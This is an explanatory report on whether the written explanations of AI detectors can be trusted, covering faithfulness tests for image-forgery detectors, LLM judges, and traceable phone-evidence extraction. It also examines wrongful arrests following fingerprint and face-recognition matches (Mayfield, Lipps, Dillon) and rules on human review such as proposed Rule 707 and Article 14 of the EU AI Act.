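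With explanations, two of the six commercial models used as judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers, while the eight open models, which anyone can download, rejected about 20 percentage points fewer. The researchers ran the commercial models at their lowest reasoning settings, so the results may understate what those models can do. Telling judges to be conservative or to work out their own answer first helped on average, but the instruction to be conservative made one model slightly worse.

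### What model readers can tell us about people

The October study used language models as readers, so it could include more than 21,000 combinations of question, answer and explanation, far more than any group of analysts would agree to judge. Its results apply directly to a laboratory that wants one model to review another's reports, but they only offer ideas about how people would respond.

Neither study asked people to make the decisions. In the October study, four people rated the questions and the quality of the explanations, but did not judge answers with and without the explanations. Unlike analysts, the model judges had no queue of other cases or court appearance ahead, and they could not look for more evidence. Lukassen and colleagues call their results "behavioural analogues" of human responses. They cite Bona and colleagues (2024), who found that language models match people's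 ratings of broad qualities but are less reliable at checking numbers, which was much of the judges' task. Lukassen and colleagues think people may be even more susceptible to fluent text than models are, but this has not been tested.

Experiments with people support some of the findings. As in the October study, making a narrative more persuasive did not increase its effect on participants in Marusich and colleagues' experiment. The placebo result is harder to extend to professionals, because sham explanations did not make the fraud analysts in Amarasinghe and colleagues' study more confident.

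### How a forgery detector learns to write reasons

Older image forgery detectors usually return only a label or a score, often based on traces that people can't see. Many newer ones also use a multimodal model to write reasons. In *ForenX*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) first trained such a detector on images with captions and labels for real or AI-generated. They then trained it further on 8,215 images, of which 2,215 were AI-generated pictures with written reasons for calling them fake.

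Human annotators and a second model, GPT-4 Vision, produced those reasons together. The annotators drew boxes around parts of each picture that looked wrong and described the faults. The researchers then told GPT-4 Vision that the picture was AI-generated and asked it to summarise the evidence, using the picture and the annotators' notes.

In the paper's example, a man in a suit holds a phone. The annotators noted mismatched eyes, overly smooth skin, six fingers on one hand and a phone that was too long. GPT-4 Vision's summary kept only the point about the phone, leaving out the sixth finger, perhaps the strongest evidence in the picture. It added that the lapels might be asymmetrical, and listed distorted patterns and inconsistent lighting as possible signs of AI generation. Tan, Wang and colleagues say they left out some details to comply with OpenAI's restrictions. ForenX learned to write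 from summaries prepared in this way.

This training teaches a detector to write the kind of reasons that people and GPT-4 Vision give for a picture already known to be fake. It does not require those reasons to be what produced the detector's verdict. ForenX's results suggest that the verdicts and the written reasons may be partly separate. Its average accuracy on one benchmark barely changed, from 97.8% before it learned from the written reasons to 97.6% afterwards. However, the detector might already have been using the faults those reasons describe, and only learned to name them during this training.

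Training a detector to write reasons can improve its performance. *When Eyes Betray AI* (2026) describes FakeVLM, a detector trained on about 104,000 images with captions that point out visible faults. Having it answer in prose instead of giving a label raised its score on one benchmark by 2.7 percentage points. The captions may have helped it detect more faults, but an average gain doesn't show which fault led to the verdict on any one image.

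### Why high ratings do not establish faithfulness

Tan, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare ForenX's reasons with reference lists prepared in the same way as the training examples. ForenX averaged 76.0 on qualities such as relevance and reasonableness, against 71.8 for a simpler system. Twenty people also rated the reasons for 100 fake pictures and preferred ForenX's. Because none of the pictures was genuine, the ratings can't show how people would have responded to a persuasive argument that a genuine photograph was fake. Both evaluations compared the reasons with a picture or another text, not with what happened inside the detector.

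Later systems have similar problems. *Seeing Before Reasoning* (2025) used a language model to rate explanations and applied a large penalty whenever the verdict was wrong. The rating therefore depends partly on accuracy, so a high rating can't serve as evidence that good explanations accompany right verdicts. The penalty may still be sensible for ranking products.

*Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) reports a check of "reasoning faithfulness" in which a list of reasons passes if at least one is valid. Fewer than 5% of the lists for images failed, compared with more than 10% of those for videos. A list with one real fault and four invented ones would pass. The most common problem with images was extra, invented faults, such as unnatural textures in areas that had none. An analyst who copied such a list into a court report could face questions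 about every invented fault.

Researchers often use models to grade these explanations because human grading is slow and expensive. *Explainable AI-Generated Image Detection RewardBench* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses about 3,000 annotated examples to test how well models do this. If a plausible explanation can make a model accept a wrong answer, a model may also give high marks to a plausible account of a fault that isn't there.

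Written reasons can be false even when the verdict is right. In *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), models correctly noticed that two pictures differed but misdescribed the difference, for example by reporting a change of colour as a change of position. According to *Beyond Generation* (2026), detectors sometimes reach the right answer by relying on a shortcut in the test images and then describe a distortion that doesn't exist.

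Models can also give coherent reasons and still often be wrong. In *LLMs Are Not Yet Ready for Deepfake Image Detection*, Tariq, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested four general-purpose models on 100 images. The researchers judged the reasons from ChatGPT and Claude the most coherent and detailed. But on face swaps and re-enactments, in which software alters a real person's face or expression, ChatGPT caught 77% and Claude only 30%. Newer models have replaced these, but Sharma's fraud agent also gave coherent reasons while making frequent mistakes.

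An explanation can therefore be good in three separate ways, each of which needs its own test:

| What the explanation might be | How to test it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| True of the item | Compare every claim with the picture or record | The detector describes a distortion that isn't there |
| Faithful to the detector | Change what the explanation cites and see whether the score changes | The detector cites the lighting but relied on an invisible trace |
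| A sign that the verdict is right | Compare the accuracy of verdicts with stronger and weaker explanations | The fraud agent writes an equally coherent rationale for its mistakes |

### Testing faithfulness by changing the evidence

In one of ForenX's examples, the detector calls a picture fake partly because a microphone has nothing holding it up. A researcher could test that reason by adding a stand to the picture and running the detector again. Any edit might disturb the detector, so the researcher would also make an edit of the same size somewhere else, such as on a blank wall. The effect of the missing stand would be:

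effect of the cited fault = score after the edit to the wall − score after adding the stand

Suppose a score near 1 means "fake". If the detector gives 0.93 after the edit to the wall and 0.55 after adding the stand, the missing stand mattered a good deal. If it gives 0.93 both times, the missing stand probably did not drive the verdict. A single test could still mislead, because a picture with several faults may keep a high score when a researcher repairs only one. The researcher would then need to repair the faults together.

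Detectors that use a short list of measured features are easier to test. *NotAI.AI* (2026) presents a detector of AI-generated text that calculates how much each feature contributed to its score. Together, the contributions reproduce the score almost exactly. A language model turned them into prose, and two other models checked 500 of the explanations against the original figures. One judged that 98.8% correctly stated which way the features had pushed the score, and the other judged that 95.4% did, but they rarely flagged the same explanations as faulty. An ordinary program could probably compare directions and numbers more reliably. The paper states that the test covers whether the prose matches the detector's evidence, not whether the verdict is right.

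Faithful explanations are valuable partly because they can expose a detector that is right for a bad reason. An early version of Sharma's classifier was almost perfect because it used the sender's account balance. The change in balance matched the payment almost exactly in 99.45% of frauds but only 21.3% of legitimate payments, probably because of a quirk in the simulator. A faithful explanation would have included the balance, which might have made someone who knew the data suspicious. A plausible story about the timing of the payment would have hidden the problem. Sharma removed the sender's balances before running the main tests.

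### Tracing an item back to the phone

An analyst can check what a model reports finding on a phone by opening the record it came from. *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (Khatiwala, Addai and Xu, 2026) tested a system designed to make this easy. GPT-4 extracted items such as email addresses, searches and times from 2,000 database rows. The rows came from a copy of a phone used in competitions run by Cellebrite, a digital forensics company.

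The system gives each row an identifier, such as "788492af_messages_42". The first part is a short code calculated from the device, file location and database name, and the rest points to row 42 of the "messages" table. An analyst can use the identifier to find the original row and compare it with what the model reported. This comparison is full verification because the row existed before the model read it.

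Of the 42 items that GPT-4 reported, 40 were correct. The researchers then linked related items and found that 68 of the 72 links were valid. One invalid link connected an email address to Twitter activity without any log to support it. The identifier could be used to confirm where the address came from, but not that it was related to that activity. The researchers found the mistake by comparing the links with the competition's solution, which an analyst on a real case wouldn't have.

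The identifiers also can't help with evidence the model misses. Khatiwala and colleagues report that the system found 100% of the relevant items, but they calculated this by assuming it had missed none. They also sampled only every sixth row for the test. A real investigation would need a separate search of the rows the model didn't report to estimate how much it missed.

Even a small change to an item can matter. GPT-4's instructions were to correct inconsistencies and remove stray characters. In one example, an email address begins "heisenbergercarro" in the original row but "heisenbergcarro" in the cleaned version, which has a confidence score of 10 out of 10. Elsewhere the paper gives the longer spelling as the extracted one, so this may be a typing error by the researchers. But the two addresses could belong to different people, and an analyst would have to open the row to see which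 one was on the phone.

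## Wrongful arrests, court disputes and rules on human review

In some real cases, police have missed simple checks, such as finding out where a suspect was on the day of the crime. Official reviews and court papers can reconstruct these failures in more detail than an experiment can, because investigators can question the people involved and read their notes. However, the writers know how the case ended, which can make a missed warning look more obvious than it was at the time. In a lawsuit, the account may also come from only one side.

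### Brandon Mayfield and the fingerprint from Madrid

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and sent images of them to the FBI. An FBI examiner plotted the features of one fingerprint and searched a database of millions of prints, which returned 20 candidates. One was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. On 19 March, the examiner concluded that Mayfield had left the fingerprint. A second examiner verified the identification, and a unit chief agreed with it.

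The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) traces the error to several causes. The man who left the mark, an Algerian named Ouhnane Daoud, was not in the database. The search instead found Mayfield, whose fingerprint was unusually similar. The general arrangement of ten points in the mark matched both men's fingerprints.

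The examiners then began to see points in the mark that weren't there, because they had seen them in Mayfield's print. The Dutch police use blue markings to expose this kind of circular reasoning. The examiners also relied on pores and ridge edges, which are so small that they vary between impressions of the same finger. When the whole upper left part of the mark did not fit Mayfield's print, they explained it as a separate touch, perhaps by another person, although the ridges flowed consistently across the gap. Each of their explanations was plausible, but they needed too many of them. Under the FBI's own rule, one difference without a valid explanation should have prevented an identification.

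The FBI examiners also had a clear reason to reconsider on 13 April, when the Spanish laboratory reported that Mayfield's prints did not match. Two days later, they said they were "absolutely confident", without having asked why the Spanish disagreed. Agents watched Mayfield 24 hours a day and found nothing that specifically linked him to the attacks, but they arrested him on 6 May. On 19 May, an expert appointed by the court became the fourth person to agree that the mark was Mayfield's. The Spanish laboratory had kept looking, and the error surfaced that same day when Spanish police told the FBI that they had matched the mark to Daoud. Mayfield left custody the next day, after two weeks.

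A database search can mislead even an examiner who has no special faith in it, because it picks out the strangers whose prints are hardest to tell from the right person's. Some members of a panel of fingerprint experts blamed the Madrid misidentification on overconfidence in the search system, a form of automation bias. Hefetz (2025), in *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence*, similarly writes that the examiners relied on the candidate list without a fully independent, blind re-examination. The Inspector General's investigators were not persuaded that faith in the software was to blame, since the same examiner had searched for at least seven other marks from Madrid without identifying anyone. They seem to be right that he did not simply defer to the list.

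The second examiner knew the first one's conclusion. The investigators found no compelling evidence that this caused the mistake, partly because the court's expert made it too, without any pressure to agree with a colleague. Office pressure therefore can't fully explain the mistake, but expectation might, since the expert was reviewing an identification that the FBI had already made. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) cites an FBI study in which independent second examinations caught every false identification. The two men's prints were so alike that four people might have made the same mistake independently, but it is easier to understand when examiners knew about an earlier identification.

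Learning about Mayfield's background may also have kept the examiners from rechecking their identification. They didn't know his religion when they identified him, but by the time of the Spanish report they knew that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a custody case. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been a different sort of person.

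By 2011 the FBI required examiners to record their reading of a mark before they looked at anyone's known prints. It had also introduced blind verification for the riskiest cases, such as those with a single identified mark. In ordinary verifications, the second examiner still knew the first one's conclusion and which finger to look at.

### Angela Lipps and Robert Dillon

The best-documented recent case began with a series of bank frauds in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in West Fargo used Clearview AI, a face search system with billions of photographs copied from the internet. According to their statement, quoted in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* (Sottile, 2026), the system identified a potential suspect "with similar features to Angela Lipps", a 50-year-old grandmother. The West Fargo police did not have enough evidence to charge anyone, but they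 sent the report to the Fargo police.

A Fargo detective then compared the surveillance video with Lipps's social media accounts and driving licence photo, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). This comparison used the same evidence as the search, her face, so it was not an independent check, though it may have felt like one. A system that searches billions of photographs is likely to find someone who looks very like the person in the video, and that resemblance will probably show in their other photographs too.

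The detectives also assumed that West Fargo had sent the pictures to the state's face search system, but Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) reports that it had not. A different system might have returned someone else and raised a doubt, but it could not have shown whether Lipps was in North Dakota, because it would still have compared only faces.

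A judge signed a warrant on 1 July 2025, and police arrested Lipps in Tennessee on 14 July. She spent over three months in jail there before her transfer to North Dakota. Her lawyer then produced bank records of purchases she had made in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. These records came from outside the face search and could have been available before the arrest. The case against her ended on 24 December.

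Some facts are still in dispute. Fargo's police chief told Sottile that investigators had also taken steps "independent of AI", but it isn't clear what other evidence they had. The police could not determine whether Lipps spent part of her time in the Tennessee jail for a probation violation. Biometric Update's *Fargo facial recognition saga sees police admit errors* reports that prosecutors can bring the charges again and that the chief had still not cleared her. Lipps says she had never been to North Dakota before. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reports that she sued the city and a detective in September 2026. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, detective over wrongful arrest tied to facial recognition* (Carmenaty, 2026) reports that she is seeking $10 million.

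In Robert Dillon's case, the police seem to have made better checks and disregarded the results. This account comes from *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, a statement by the ACLU of Florida, the civil liberties group that represents him. Someone had tried to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. A sheriff's office employee ran grainy surveillance photos through a face search, which identified Dillon as a possible match. A restaurant worker then picked his photo out of a line-up, and the police obtained a warrant.

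Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports a similarity score of 93%. The score measures only how alike the software found the two faces, but someone could easily misread it as a 93% chance that Dillon was the man.

Dillon denied any involvement when an investigator telephoned him in December 2023. Deputies arrested him eight months later, according to *AI Facial Recognition Technology Under Scrutiny in Florida Lawsuit*. The police had searched a database of licence-plate readings and found no trace of his car near the restaurant. The ACLU of Florida alleges that they left this out of the warrant application, along with the fact that the suspect was a "regular" there. If so, the police had already found contrary evidence, and requiring them to search for it would not have been enough without also requiring them to show it to the judge.

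The line-up may have looked like independent support, but it was weaker than it seemed. A rule from probability shows why:

odds of guilt after the line-up = odds before × (chance that the witness picks the culprit ÷ chance that the witness picks this man if he is innocent)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a witness would pick the culprit from a line-up 60% of the time and an innocent man of ordinary appearance 10% of the time. A pick multiplies the odds of guilt by six, which raises an even chance to about 86%. But if software selected the innocent man for his close likeness to the culprit, the witness might pick him 50% of the time. A pick would then multiply the odds by only 1.2, raising an even chance to about 55%. The same problem affects any check that relies on the resemblance that made someone a suspect.

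| Case | What the search returned | Checks that relied on the same resemblance | Evidence against the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayfield, 2004 | 20 candidate fingerprints | Two more FBI examiners and the court's expert reviewed the match | The Spanish laboratory reported no match and later identified Daoud |
| Lipps, 2025 | A potential suspect with similar features | A detective looked at more photos of her | Bank records showed purchases in Tennessee |
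| Dillon, 2024 (his allegations) | A possible match with a score of 93% | A witness picked his photo from a line-up | Licence-plate readers had no record of his car near the restaurant |

### Why known cases give no error rate

ACLU of Georgia's *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests* gives a campaign group's count of wrongful arrests that followed police reliance on face recognition. The count can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows the total number of wrongful arrests after a face match or the total number of arrests after one. A search that leads to the right person may never be mentioned in public, and no lawsuit records a bad match that an investigator rules out before an arrest.

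The wrongful arrests that come to light are probably unusual too. Lipps lived more than 1,000 miles from the crime, and Dillon lived five hours away. Randal Reid, from Georgia, spent nearly a week in jail after a face search wrongly linked him to a case in Louisiana. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that he received a $200,000 settlement. Distance helps suspects prove they were somewhere else. Someone who lives near the crime scene and pays in cash might find it much harder to expose the same error.

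### Asking for the source code

In these cases, a person could look at the two faces or prints and disagree with the software, but that is much harder with DNA mixtures. A swab from a gun may carry DNA from several people, and software calculates how much more probable the results are if the suspect contributed DNA than if they didn't. An analyst can't realistically reproduce the calculation by hand. Defence lawyers have therefore asked for the program's source code, and developers have replied that it is a trade secret.

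American courts have disagreed about whether the defence may examine a program's code, even when the program was the same. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court refused access to TrueAllele's code because the defence had not shown a specific need for it. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to the code under a protective order, which limits how experts may use what they learn. At ten lines an hour, reviewing the program's roughly 170,000 lines would take 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work.

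Disclosing a program's code can reveal important problems. In 2016 a federal judge in New York ordered the city's medical examiner to give the defence the code for its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool. A defence expert found that under some conditions the program dropped data from its calculation. The laboratory had not disclosed this, and someone who saw only the final number could not have known it.

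Even so, reading the code does not establish whether the number in a particular case is right. An expert would also need to run the program on mixtures with known contributors, similar to the evidence in quality and number of people, to see how often it wrongly implicates someone. A licence to use the working program could therefore be more useful to the defence than a week spent reading its code, though the code may help to explain a bad result.

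### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

A proposed rule on AI evidence might require American judges to consider access of this kind, among other things. Federal judges already assess the reliability of an expert's methods under Rule 702, including any AI the expert used. But Furman (2026) says in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that Rule 702 would not clearly apply to a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a face recognition system and presented its output without knowing how it works.

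Rule 707 would hold that output to the same standard as an expert's testimony. The side offering it would have to show that it helps the judge or jury, is based on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods applied reliably to the case. A draft revised in May 2026 would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The accompanying note suggests that judges consider whether anyone has tested the system in similar conditions, whether its output can be reproduced, and whether the other side and independent evaluators could use the system.

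Here the judge does the checking and must find it more likely than not that the output is reliable. Experience with Rule 702 suggests that judges don't always do this. The committee amended that rule in 2023 partly because many courts had left questions of reliability to the jury when the judge should have decided them first. In its 2011 review, the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General also observed that courts had almost always admitted fingerprint evidence when defendants challenged its scientific basis.

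Supporters such as the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The Justice Department opposes the rule, arguing that it "would serve little purpose" because existing rules already cover relevant evidence, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes other objections, including that the rule could cover routine location data and that the cost of experts would favour richer litigants. The cost objection is serious for defendants, who may also want to use AI evidence.

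The rule is not in force, and its prospects are poor. The committee received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026) and decided in May to study the draft further instead of publishing it again. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that experts at a meeting on 15 October struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software. Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reports that by 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the wider effort to write AI rules.

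The same committee has drafted a rule on deepfakes but is holding it in reserve. Someone who claims that a recording is fake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to show that the recording is more likely than not authentic. Where fakes are rare, a detector's "fake" verdict would be weak support for the first step. Only 15 of the 931 judges in a survey reported dealing with a deepfake issue.

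The proposed Rule 707 would not have prevented the arrests of Mayfield, Lipps or Dillon, even if it had been in force. The federal rules of evidence generally don't apply when a judge issues an arrest warrant, and Lipps and Dillon faced state charges. To prevent a wrongful arrest, a rule has to apply while police are still deciding whether to believe the match.

### Two reviewers under the EU AI Act

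Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, override it and stay aware of automation bias. But an analyst who knows about that bias from training or an on-screen warning could still accept every verdict without checking it.

Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as identifying a face caught on CCTV. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which could include the cases in which a mistake leads to jail.

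Requiring two reviewers is a good safeguard against one person's carelessness. But Article 14 does not explicitly require the second reviewer to be unaware of the first one's answer, and the FBI had more than two people confirm its mistaken identification of Mayfield. Article 14 also does not specify what the reviewers must look at. Two officers could separately study Lipps's licence photo and agree that she resembled the woman in the video without asking where she had been.

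Article 14 has not been tested in practice because its duties do not yet apply. They were due to begin in August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometric identification.

### Treating a face match as a lead only

Many police forces describe a face match as a lead, which means that officers need other evidence before they arrest anyone. This rule comes closest to requiring verification, but its effect depends largely on what counts as other evidence. Fargo's police could cite the detective's comparison of photographs, and Jacksonville Beach's police could cite the line-up. Both rely on the same resemblance that produced the match, so a department could follow the policy fully and still have no independent evidence.

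Detroit has a stricter rule, which it agreed to in 2024 to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested after a face search. Officers may not arrest someone on a face match alone, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. They need independent evidence that links the person to the crime. Enforcing this rule would have prevented Dillon's arrest, if the facts are as he alleges.

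Fargo responded in March 2026 with a temporary directive that mostly controls who may run a search. According to Prairie Public, only criminal investigators may use face recognition, a unit commander must approve its use beforehand, and the search must go through a state or federal body. The police may not use another department's system, and the commander must track every submission. None of these rules requires anyone to check where a suspect was. The outgoing chief hoped that a commander would suggest further steps before a case went to prosecutors, but the required approval comes before the search, when there is no suspect to check. Biometric Update reported that West Fargo planned to keep using Clearview and lending it to other agencies.

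### Responsibility without better decisions

The argument for all these rules is that they can counter a department's wish to close a case without checking. An investigator who wants another day to request bank records can cite a policy. A defence lawyer can ask what the second reviewer examined, and a judge can refuse a warrant if the application omits this. If skipping a check could lose the department a conviction or force it to pay a settlement, the department also has a reason to allow time for one.

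Critics can reply that a rule requiring human review may only decide who takes the blame. If a reviewer must sign off each match but has two minutes and the same two photographs, the reviewer becomes responsible for an error they had little chance of catching, and the department can say that a human made the decision. Osborne and other forensic specialists have organised a workshop on this danger. Its notice, ISHI's *Human Intelligence in the Age of AI*, warns that oversight can degrade into a "check-the-box" review.

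Workplace practice gives the critics some support. Prison officials in Catalonia seldom change a risk assessment, though they are free to, and the crime-linkage analysts who looked beyond their tool had expertise, other databases and plenty of time. A right to overrule the detector seems to have little effect without those resources.

Rules are more likely to change decisions if they require a specific check that others can confirm was done. A police force could require investigators to look for a record of the suspect's whereabouts from a source unconnected to the face search, and to attach the result to the warrant application even if it favours the suspect. This would have addressed both Lipps's case and the omission that Dillon alleges. The check would not always be conclusive, because many innocent people have no record of where they were, and a missing record is not evidence of guilt.

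Departments could also test whether such a rule works. Fargo's commander already has to track every search. If the department also recorded which matches investigators rejected, on what evidence, and how the remaining cases ended, it would have some of the figures missing from a list of lawsuits.
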